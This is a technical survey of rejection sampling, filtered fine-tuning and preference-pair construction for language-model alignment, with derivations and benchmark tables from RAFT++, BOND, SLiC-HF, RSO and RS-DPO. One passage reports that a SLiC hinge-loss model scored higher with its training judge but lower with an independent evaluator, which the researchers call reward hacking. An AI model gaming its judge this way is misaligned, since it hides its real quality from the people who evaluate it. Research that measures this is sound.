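The early Llama 2 rounds trained only on the best samples from the preceding version. Overall quality improved, but the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds and reports that this fixed the problem, although it gives no figures. The best sampling temperature also changed as training progressed, so Meta had to readjust it. After RLHF, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 for batches of 10 to 100 responses.

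Llama 2's overall results do not isolate the effect of filtering, because the final models were also trained with PPO. The 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of human-judged comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%. Meta kept the filtering step for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes typically sampling 10 to 30 responses per prompt and adding the one the reward model scored highest to the supervised fine-tuning data.

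A more recent system uses filtered fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report from Tencent, describes a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. Tencent first used reinforcement learning to improve the model's step-by-step reasoning, then sampled four responses per question from the resulting model. It kept responses with correct final answers and sound reasoning, as judged by another language model, and favoured questions on which the kept responses agreed. This left about one million examples for fine-tuning.

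Tencent fine-tuned the original pre-trained checkpoint on the filtered reasoning and ordinary question-and-answer data, instead of continuing to train the model that wrote the reasoning. It wanted to transfer the reasoning without the narrow range of outputs that reinforcement learning had produced. It then trained the new model with a second stage of reinforcement learning.

### The link to reinforcement learning

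With a pass/fail judge and fresh samples, filtered fine-tuning is itself a form of reinforcement learning. Let $p$ be the probability that the current policy solves a prompt, which is the total probability of the correct responses $C$. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived the gradient of its logarithm:

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \in C\big].$$

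The middle step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. The expression on the right is the average fine-tuning update over the policy's correct responses. Sampling from the current policy, discarding the incorrect responses and fine-tuning on the rest therefore increases $\log p$. The standard policy gradient increases $p$ by following $\nabla p$, which is the same vector multiplied by $p$.

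*Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies ReST to one round of sampling and one round of fine-tuning per iteration. It derives the logarithm differently, by basing this procedure on expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that here maximises the log-probability of getting a high reward.

The extra factor of $p$ changes how much each prompt counts. The policy gradient multiplies a prompt's shared vector by 0.1 if the model solves that prompt 10% of the time, and by 0.9 if it solves it 90% of the time. Filtered fine-tuning uses the full vector in both cases, so it gives the hard prompt nine times as much weight relative to the easy one as the policy gradient does. This is because filtered fine-tuning maximizes $\log p$, which rises by 0.095 when $p$ goes from 10% to 11% but by only 0.011 when $p$ goes from 90% to 91%.

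In practice, the number of samples limits this effect. With $M$ samples per prompt, the model fails every time with probability $(1-p)^M$, and the prompt then contributes nothing. The expected update becomes

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^M}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

The table gives the multiplier on $\nabla p$ for both prompts. It includes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses per prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Davis and Recht showed that, with large groups, GRPO maximises a different function of the success probability, $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

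| Update | Prompt solved 10% of the time | Prompt solved 90% of the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, 4 samples | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, 16 samples | 8.1 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, unlimited samples | 10 | 1.1 | 9 |
| GRPO, large groups | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 |

These figures assume that every prompt with a correct response counts equally, because the developer either keeps one correct response per prompt or averages the loss over each prompt's correct responses. If the developer instead pools all correct responses, the easy prompt supplies nine times as many examples as the hard one. The extra weight on hard prompts then disappears, and the expected update is proportional to the ordinary policy gradient.

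Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success probability. A model flexible enough to solve every prompt has the same optimum under all of them, so the choice mainly affects the path training takes. None of them helps with a prompt the model never solves.

The filtered fine-tuning gradient equals $\nabla \log p$ only while the samples come from the current policy, so the equality no longer holds after the first update on a stored batch. Gulcehre and colleagues noted the same limit for ReST, whose update resembles a policy gradient only near the start of training on a batch. After that, the fine-tuning loss moves the model towards the older policy's filtered distribution, regardless of what the current policy would write.

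Importance sampling can partly correct for this. It multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when sampled. A token that has become twice as likely counts twice as much, because the current policy would produce it twice as often. These ratios can become extreme, so developers usually clip them, which stops a token from contributing once its ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update.

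In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) added both corrections, importance sampling and clipping, to RAFT and called the result RAFT++. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2024 Alibaba model, averaged 56.1% accuracy on mathematics problems when trained with RAFT++, compared with 52.3% with RAFT. Importance sampling without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, perhaps because a few very large ratios destabilised training.

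### What the rejected outputs contribute

Fine-tuning on winners discards everything the judge rejected. Xiong and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing RAFT with algorithms that also learn from failures. In each round, they sampled four responses to each of 1,024 mathematics problems and checked the final answers automatically. Reinforce, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, gave correct responses a reward of 1 and incorrect ones a reward of −1, so it made failures less likely as well as making successes more likely. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks:

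| Method | Learns from failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 points on the Llama model, and it beat Reinforce and PPO on both. Discarding failures therefore reduced final accuracy only slightly. This is good evidence that filtering provides a useful training signal, but weaker evidence for offline training, because every method drew new samples in every round. The automatic checker also avoided most of the errors that a learned judge would make.

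Discarding failures became a disadvantage later in training. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed at around the hundredth round and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of the RAFT++ policy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, had fallen much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues concluded that the model was no longer generating enough different solutions to find better ones. Training on a successful response raises its probability at the expense of all other responses, including correct ones that were not in the batch, while penalising a failed response moves probability back to the alternatives.

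A change to the clipping rule supports this explanation. When the researchers let token probabilities rise further before clipping them, the Llama model's entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ did better late in training. RAFT++ still did not learn from failures, so part of the benefit of learning from them seems to come from keeping outputs varied, which a developer can also do in other ways.

Removing the prompts on which all four responses were wrong gave Reinforce its largest improvement. On such prompts, Reinforce lowers the probability of every response and has no correct one to make more likely. Removing only the prompts on which all four responses were right helped little. Reinforce-Rej, which removes both kinds of prompts, scored 56.4% on the Qwen model and 28.5% on the Llama model, about the same as GRPO.

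Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce to this filtering. If all the rewards in a group are equal, subtracting their mean leaves zero, so GRPO ignores the prompt. Their own experiments included a version of Reinforce that only subtracted the group mean. It would ignore the same prompts, yet its reward did not improve and it moved further from the starting policy, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation. Dropping groups in which every answer was wrong clearly helped Reinforce, but the experiments don't show how much of GRPO's success this explains.

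### Imitating the best-of-N distribution

Another way to improve on fine-tuning with winners is to change how the model imitates them. The goal is a model whose single response is as good as the best of $N$ responses from the reference policy, so that users don't have to generate $N$ responses for each prompt.

Fine-tuning on best-of-N winners minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_N$ is the best-of-N distribution and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. The forward KL averages over responses from $\pi_N$, while the backward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_N)$, averages over responses from $\pi_\theta$. Both are zero when the distributions match, but they penalise different errors when the model cannot match $\pi_N$ exactly. The forward KL heavily penalises giving low probability to responses that best-of-N often returns, so the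 model spreads its probability widely and may include poor responses. The backward KL penalises producing responses that best-of-N rarely returns, so the model concentrates on a narrower set of good responses.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimised the backward divergence. They showed that this is close to maximising

$$(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log F^-(y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

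where $F^-(y)$, the response's rank, is again the fraction of the reference policy's output that scores lower than $y$. This is the standard RLHF objective with the reshaped reward of best-of-N in place of the judge's score. To estimate the rank, they sampled responses from the reference policy and counted how many scored lower. They then optimised the objective with PPO.

In an experiment that trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, each method was run at several strengths. Variational best-of-N produced half of the models with the best available trade-offs between reward and KL divergence, more than PPO with the ordinary objective, DPO or a related imitation method. Fine-tuning on the winning outputs alone gave a poor trade-off. Actual best-of-N sampling still did better than any of the trained models.

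*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) combined the two divergences. A summarisation experiment with $N = 8$ compared forward KL, backward KL and an equal mixture of both. The mixture brought the model close to the best-of-N distribution under both divergences, and its summaries ranked about as high as those from backward KL alone. Forward KL alone, which is fine-tuning on winners, did worse.

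Estimating ranks and collecting winners both become expensive when $N$ is large, so Sessa and colleagues used small steps. Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, repeatedly trains the model towards the best of two responses from an anchor, a slowly updated average of the model's own recent weights. Each step needs three responses per prompt:

- The model fine-tunes on the better of two responses from the anchor.
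- It also writes one response of its own, which receives a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor responses and zero otherwise.

The penalty of $-\log 16$ gives a response of median quality the correct average reward. Such a response loses to both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\frac{1}{4}\log 16 = \log 0.5$, the logarithm of its rank.

On Gemma 7B, a Google model from 2024, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than Reinforce did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1, and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists an improved version of BOND among the methods used in Gemma 3's reinforcement learning stage.

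Variational best-of-N and BOND cannot train on a fixed dataset, because the backward divergence requires new responses from the model throughout training, each scored by the judge. They are therefore online algorithms that use best-of-N as their target.

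## How are filtered outputs turned into preference pairs?

Preference pairs use some of the low-scoring responses that fine-tuning on only the winning responses discards. Sampling and judging can stay the same, so the developer only has to choose which responses to pair and which loss to use.

### SLiC-HF

An early version of this came from Google. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted a method called sequence likelihood calibration to human preferences. Their loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ is

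$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{fix}} \mid x).$$

The first term falls to zero once the chosen response is $e^\delta$ times as likely as the rejected one. The experiments use $\delta = 1$, so a pair stops contributing to this term at a ratio of about 2.7. The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a fixed response $y_{\text{fix}}$, either a human-written answer or the best sample, and it keeps the model near its starting point. Unlike DPO, this loss needs no copy of the reference policy.

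Zhao and colleagues tried two sources of preference pairs for training a model to summarise Reddit posts. The first was a set of 64,000 human comparisons of summaries that other models had written. For the second, they trained a judge on those comparisons and used it to rank eight new summaries per post from the fine-tuned policy. The policy was T5-large, a 2019 Google model with 770 million parameters.

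The better of the two judges was pairwise: it compared two summaries and picked one. Its picks matched human preferences on 73.2% of held-out comparisons, against 71.3% for a reward model that scored one summary at a time. It ranked eight candidates through a knockout tournament, and each of the seven matches produced one preference pair.

The table shows how often the pairwise judge preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones:

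| Training | Win rate | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the responses people chose | 51.7% | 31.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| SLiC loss on human pairs | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| SLiC loss on ranked samples | 86.2% | 38.0 |

With eight samples per post, the model's win rate was 65% when it imitated the best sample and 86% when it learned from preference pairs. One reason is that a pairwise loss, unlike imitation, can train the policy to produce better outputs than the best samples in the dataset.

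The same judge ranked the samples and measured these win rates, which favours the last row, but human raters reached a similar verdict. On 100 posts, they chose the summary from the SLiC model 73% of the time, the human-written one 13% of the time, and the one from the model that imitated winners 5% of the time. The SLiC summaries were longer, but raters still preferred them among summaries of similar length.

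Training on human-labeled pairs worked almost as well as training on ranked samples, but it was less stable. The summaries kept getting longer, so Zhao and colleagues had to use the judge to pick a checkpoint. They suspect this happened because the pairs contained text from other models that the policy would rarely generate.

They also compared their summaries with published ones from a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained with PPO in 2020. Raters preferred the SLiC model 66% of the time when the pairwise judge had ranked its samples and 56% of the time when the pointwise reward model had, though the second result was not statistically significant. The SLiC summaries were again slightly longer, and the two systems did about equally well at matched lengths. Because the systems also used different base models, the comparison is weak evidence about whether offline pairs can replace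 online training in general.

### How RSO builds its pairs

SLiC-HF takes its samples from the starting model. Liu and colleagues argued that pairs should come from the target policy instead, and designed RSO to approximate this. The method has five steps:

1. Train a pairwise judge on human comparisons. The judge was T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters.
2. Sample 64 candidates for each prompt from the supervised model and give each one a score.
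3. Keep eight of them by rejection sampling. For each candidate, draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and accept the candidate if $u < \exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$.
4. Match the eight responses into four pairs and have the judge label each pair.
5. Train the policy on the labelled pairs.

Rejection sampling needs a score for each response, but a pairwise judge only compares two responses. Liu and colleagues therefore compared every candidate response with one randomly chosen response and used the candidate's log-odds of winning as its score. A candidate with an 88% chance of winning scores about 2.

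Scoring takes 63 comparisons per prompt, and labelling takes another four. This is many more than SLiC-HF needs, but the judge outputs only one token per comparison, and all prompts can run in parallel. Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time.

For the last step, they tried the logistic loss from DPO, with a coefficient $\gamma$ in place of $\beta$, and a hinge loss:

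$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - \gamma\,[\log \rho_\theta(y_c) - \log \rho_\theta(y_r)]\big),$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is the same probability ratio as in DPO. The logistic loss always gains something from widening the gap between the two responses, though less and less. The hinge loss stops at a gap of $1/\gamma$. DPO uses the same coefficient $\beta$ in its loss and in the target policy, but RSO separates the two. Its usual settings are $\beta = 0.5$ for the filter and $\gamma = 0.05$ for the loss.

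The two losses performed about equally well. The original SLiC hinge, which leaves out the reference policy, scored higher with the judge on summaries but lower with an independent evaluator. Liu and colleagues interpreted this as reward hacking.

### How much RSO gains from rejection

Liu and colleagues trained policies on three sources of pairs: the original human comparisons, plain samples from the supervised model, and samples that had passed the rejection filter. They tested them on Reddit summaries and on AnthropicHH, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. As an evaluator, they used PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, in a procedure they call AutoSxS. It compares a policy's response with the reference response in the dataset. The win rates with the logistic loss were:

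| Source of pairs | Reddit, T5-large | AnthropicHH, T5-large | Reddit, T5-XXL | AnthropicHH, T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 67.72% | 24.01% | 85.03% | 52.80% |
| Plain samples | 69.02% | 39.56% | 85.66% | 66.79% |
| Samples after rejection | 71.86% | 40.98% | 86.01% | 70.26% |

On Reddit, the small policy gained 4.1 points over human pairs, 2.8 of them from rejection. On AnthropicHH, it gained 17.0 points, 15.6 of them from plain sampling. The larger policy gained little from either plain sampling or rejection on Reddit, where it already won 85% of comparisons. On AnthropicHH, it gained 14 points from plain sampling and another 3.5 from rejection.

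On some tasks, a developer who replaces human comparisons with ranked samples can therefore get most of the benefit without the rejection filter. It is unclear why conversations benefited so much more than summaries, since the human comparisons in both datasets cover text from other models.

Human raters favored RSO more strongly than AutoSxS did. Shown responses from all three small policies, they chose RSO's 48% of the time on Reddit and 31% on AnthropicHH. On Reddit, they chose the policy trained on plain samples less often than the one trained on human pairs (10% against 21%), reversing AutoSxS's order. Judging by the raters' choices, RSO's whole advantage on Reddit came from rejection. On AnthropicHH, the policy trained on plain samples beat the one trained on human pairs, 22% to 15%.

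A further experiment on Reddit separates the effect of better samples from the effect of more samples:

| Pairs for each post | AutoSxS win rate |
|---|---|
| 8 plain samples, matched at random | 68.51% |
| 64 plain samples, matched at random | 68.84% |
| 64 plain samples, full tournament | 71.08% |
| 8 samples after rejection, matched at random | 71.86% |
| 8 samples after rejection, full tournament | 71.69% |

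The first row describes the same kind of training as the 69.02% in the main comparison, so differences of half a point mean little here. Going from 8 plain samples to 64 produced eight times as many pairs but almost no improvement. A full tournament among the 64 came within a point of RSO. After the first round, a tournament compares only winners with winners, so nearly half of its pairs contain two fairly good responses. This suggests that the benefit comes from comparing better responses with each other, and that the exact acceptance rule matters less.

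Liu and colleagues also varied the strength of the filter, which is set by $\beta$. At 0, the filter keeps only the eight highest-scoring candidates, and at 5 it accepts almost every candidate. According to the judge's own win rates, $\beta = 0.5$ did better than 0, 0.05 or 5, so some selection helped, but keeping only the top candidates did not work as well.

The filter can also supply pairs for prompts that have no human comparisons. Liu and colleagues used a policy and judge trained on Reddit to generate pairs for news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. On these articles, the model trained with RSO won 39.7% of comparisons, the one trained on unfiltered samples won 38.6%, and the one trained only on the Reddit human pairs won 37.4%.

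None of these experiments includes online training. Liu and colleagues left out an RLHF baseline, saying they lacked the expertise to run one. Their results show that RSO beats other offline methods on two tasks with models that are now old and small, but not how much of the benefit of online feedback RSO recovers.

### Does DPO need pairs from the target policy?

The argument behind RSO is statistical. Liu and colleagues claimed that a maximum likelihood estimate of the target policy, meaning the policy that makes the observed preferences most probable, requires pairs sampled from that policy. This does not follow from the DPO loss. Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the pairs come. The probability of observing a pair and its label is

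$$\mu(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; P_\theta(\text{label} \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

Only the second factor depends on the policy's parameters $\theta$, so maximising the likelihood does not take into account where the pairs came from. Liu and colleagues noted in the same paper that the Bradley-Terry formula does not depend on the distribution of the pairs. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible policy, DPO would reach the same target from any source of pairs that covers every response.

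This conclusion depends on the Bradley-Terry model being correct. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proved that the DPO solution is the same for every sampling distribution with full coverage if and only if preferences follow that model exactly. If preferences follow the model, a single set of reward gaps fits every pair perfectly, so giving some pairs more weight doesn't change the solution. For the converse, the proof puts almost all the weight on one pair, which forces the solution to match that pair. A solution that is optimal for every choice of pair must therefore match all of them.

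Suppose that people prefer response X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, each 60% of the time. A 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. If nearly all the data compares X with Z, DPO learns a gap of about 0.41 between them. If the data mostly compares X with Y and Y with Z, the two gaps add up, and DPO learns a gap of about 0.81 between X and Z. Collecting more data of the same kind would not remove this difference.

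The policy can also be too limited to represent the correct rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) showed in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then finds the closest reward function the policy can express, with closeness weighted by how often each pair occurs. In their example, three responses X, Y and Z have rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter $\theta$, which starts at zero, and it gives X, Y and Z probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make X more likely only by making Y less likely.

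If most pairs compare X with Z, DPO raises $\theta$ to favour X. This lowers the probability of Y, the best response, and reduces the average reward below its starting value, even though every label agrees with the true rewards. Pairs from the target policy would help because that policy produces Y most often, and pairs containing Y push $\theta$ in the right direction. A real language model has billions of parameters, but it shares them across an enormous number of possible responses.

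The other argument for RSO is efficiency. In the four-response example, the target policy at $\beta = 1$ produces C or D 74% of the time, so estimating the gap between them accurately is important. Two draws from the reference policy give a C–D pair 4% of the time, compared with 27% for two draws from the target policy. However, comparisons between A and any other response fall from 48% of pairs to 16%, which leaves less evidence for keeping A, the worst response, unlikely.

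A response that appears in no pair is a more serious problem. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example in which the starting model generates only two responses, and a third is much worse than both. DPO can lower its loss by widening the probability ratio between the first two while moving most of the probability to the third. Pairs from the target policy don't prevent this, because the target policy generates only responses that the reference policy can also generate.

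Work on efficient sampling does not recommend drawing both responses from the target policy either. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, looked for pairs that would make a DPO update point in the same direction as the gradient of the true objective. Their solution uses two modified versions of the current policy:

$$\pi^{+} \propto \pi_\theta\, e^{\,\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi^{-} \propto \pi_\theta\, e^{-\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

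One modified version of the policy favours responses that training has already made more likely, and another favours those it has made less likely. At least half of the time, a pair contains one response from each version. Otherwise, both responses come from the unmodified policy. In a simulation with Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 Meta model, and a reward model in place of human annotators, a simplified form of this method cut annotation and computing costs by over 40% in repeated rounds of DPO.

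*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also examines how the choice of sampler affects how fast training converges. It argues that likely winners should be drawn from a distribution that favours high rewards, and likely losers from one that favours low rewards.

The PILAF result concerns the best next update, whereas RSO fixes its pairs for a whole run. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are identical and PILAF's rule reduces to plain sampling. RSO did better than plain samples, perhaps because the policy soon moves away from the reference policy and fixed pairs have to remain useful later in training.

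RSO's settings also depart from the statistical argument. If the judge's scores are correct, a loss with $\gamma = 0.05$ trains toward the target policy at $\beta = 0.05$, but the filter samples from the much milder target at $\beta = 0.5$. In the four-response example, the milder policy produces D 75% of the time and the stricter one produces it nearly every time. Two independent draws from the stricter policy would almost always be the same response, and comparing a response with itself provides no training signal. In the experiments, $\beta = 0.05$, which matches the loss, did worse than $\beta = 0.5$. RSO's success is therefore better evidence for including good responses in the comparisons than for sampling from the exact policy that the loss trains toward.

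### Reward gaps and best-versus-worst pairs

Later methods mostly dropped the attempt to sample from the target policy and selected pairs by the difference in their scores. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from a supervised model and considered all 120 possible pairs. They kept a pair if

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\tau}\right) > \eta,$$

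where $\tau$ is a scaling factor and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 0.85$, the chosen response must lead by at least 1.73 points. A prompt can contribute many pairs or none. For 10,300 prompts from AnthropicHH, this rule kept 32,640 pairs, about three per prompt.

The RS-DPO paper compares its method with other ways of using a reward model, in experiments on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 Meta model. GPT-4 graded the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval measures the win rate against an older OpenAI model.

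| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 16 | 4.84 | 60.2% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 5.26 | 65.3% |
| DPO, best against a random sample | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| DPO, best against worst | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| RS-DPO, $\eta = 0.85$ | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| PPO | 5.22 | 69.2% |

Training on preference pairs again did better than training the model to imitate the winning responses, and pairs built from the model's own samples did better than the original pairs. RS-DPO's lead over best-versus-worst pairing on AlpacaEval could be due to chance, since the scores have standard errors of about 2.5 points. RS-DPO kept its advantage on MT-Bench when Khaki and colleagues reduced its dataset to an average of one pair per prompt, so having more pairs does not fully explain that advantage.

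PPO's lower score is only weak evidence that filtering can beat an online method. To fit PPO into memory, Khaki and colleagues stored both the policy and the reward model at reduced numerical precision, and they trained for only 150 to 200 steps.

Best-versus-worst pairing is simpler than RS-DPO and needs no threshold. It draws $N$ responses, then labels the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The chosen responses follow the best-of-$N$ distribution, and the rejected ones follow the worst-of-$N$ distribution. In the four-response example with $N = 4$, the average reward gap is 1.94, compared with 1.08 for two random draws.

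This selects almost the opposite pairs to those RSO selects. A C–D pair occurs only if all four draws are C or D and both appear, which happens 0.6% of the time. The policy learns mainly from obvious contrasts, and it learns the order of good responses indirectly, from how each compares with bad ones.

The procedure is nevertheless common. *BEACON* (2025) uses it as the baseline for repeated DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 16 samples per prompt and a Skywork reward model. *DCRM* (2025) lists samples from a single model, labelled by a reward model, as one of three common types of preference dataset.

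The judge is more likely to order two responses correctly when the gap between them is wide. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) states this as a theorem. If the judge's preference probabilities are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, then as $N$ grows, the true probability of preferring the response it ranks best to the one it ranks worst is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. The bound contains $2\varepsilon$ because the judge's error can affect both the choice of pair and the estimate of how clear the preference is. The proof assumes that the true preference is certain for some pair and that the judge never makes very large mistakes, even rarely. A search for the highest score is most likely to find exactly those mistakes.

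Pace and colleagues used the pairs to train a better reward model instead of training the policy directly. On the Reddit task, they trained a pairwise judge on half of the human comparisons and had it label new samples from the policy. They then trained a pointwise reward model on an equal mixture of human and synthetic pairs:

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate of its best-of-64 choice |
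|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best against worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The win rate is how often a separate evaluator preferred the reward model's pick of 64 sampled summaries over an ordinary summary from the policy. Random pairs slightly reduced accuracy because the judge mislabelled too many of them. Best-versus-worst pairs raised accuracy, and across the tasks they helped about as much as a similar amount of new human data, or more.

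The pairwise judge that supplied the labels also had an accuracy of 72.5%, so the new reward model may mostly have learned to reproduce the judge's preferences. Pace and colleagues also credit the source of the text, because the synthetic pairs contain summaries that the policy is likely to write, while the human comparisons contain many that it is unlikely to write. The gains were smaller on tasks where the original judge was less accurate.

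*Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026), from PayPal, adapts RSO's acceptance rule, which favours high-scoring responses, to use the reward gap between two responses. It accepts a pair with probability $\exp((\Delta - \Delta_{\max})/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the pair's reward gap and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap for that prompt, so pairs with larger gaps are more likely to be kept. The reward is based on whether the model made the correct call to a shopping tool, minus a penalty for long reasoning. The penalty is larger on easier requests.

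With this method, Qwen3-8B, a 2025 Alibaba model, made the correct tool call 89.2% of the time and wrote out its reasoning for only 6.1% of requests. In addition to the filter, the method used a fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses. When Ge and colleagues removed this loss, accuracy fell to 63.8% and the model went back to reasoning on every request.

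## Which candidates and pairs are worth keeping?

A wide gap in scores makes the judge's label more reliable, but RSO did well by comparing good responses with each other. A developer with a batch of scored candidates therefore has to decide how far apart the scores in a pair should be, which of the two responses matters more, which model should write the candidates and how many to sample.

### How far apart should the two responses be?

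Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, drew 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for each prompt and picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and the ones closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. They made a DPO dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and used it to train four models, two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B (from 2023 and 2024), for a total of 84 trained models.

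The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2, whose length-controlled win rate corrects for the grader's bias toward long answers. Pairing a response scored at $\mu + 2\sigma$ with one at $\mu - 2\sigma$ did best in most cases. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pairing gave a win rate of 48.2%, compared with 43.1% for pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

Best-versus-worst pairing also got worse as the number of samples grew. The same model reached 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. All of these are well above the untrained model's 23.8%, so the extra samples wasted part of the gain without doing absolute harm. The 400-sample experiment shows where the loss came from:

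| Rejected response | Win rate, highest score chosen | Win rate, $\mu + 2\sigma$ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should score $\mu - 2\sigma$, but their figures support a looser rule. When the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, any rejected response between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and $\mu$ gives a win rate within one point of the best. They also test a recipe that rejects the lowest-scoring of five random samples and chooses the highest-scoring of all the samples. Its results mostly kept improving as the number of samples grew to 200. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but if scores follow a normal distribution, it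 averages only about $\mu - 1.2\sigma$, so these results also support the looser rule.

This also explains why best-versus-worst pairing worked well in the RS-DPO experiments, which used 16 samples. The lowest of 16 normally distributed scores averages about $\mu - 1.8\sigma$, which is inside the safe range.

It is less clear why the very worst response makes a poor contrast. Best-versus-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six pairings that Xiao and colleagues tracked, which they take as a sign of overfitting. They argue that the reward gap grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ with $n$ samples, until the DPO loss is almost flat and provides little signal. But this argument treats the judge's scores as part of the DPO loss, which does not contain them. Another possible explanation is that the lowest-scoring of several hundred responses is often abnormal, such as a garbled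 or truncated answer. *BEACON* reports that reward scores sometimes include extreme low outliers. A policy that almost never writes such answers would gain little from learning to avoid them.

### Does the chosen or the rejected response matter more?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the policy that minimises the DPO loss for any dataset, whether or not its labels come from a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. A pair of responses $a$ and $b$ then appears with $a$ as the chosen one in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and with $b$ as the chosen one in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. DPO fits the log of the ratio between these two frequencies, which splits into one term for $a$ and one for $b$. The result is

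$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

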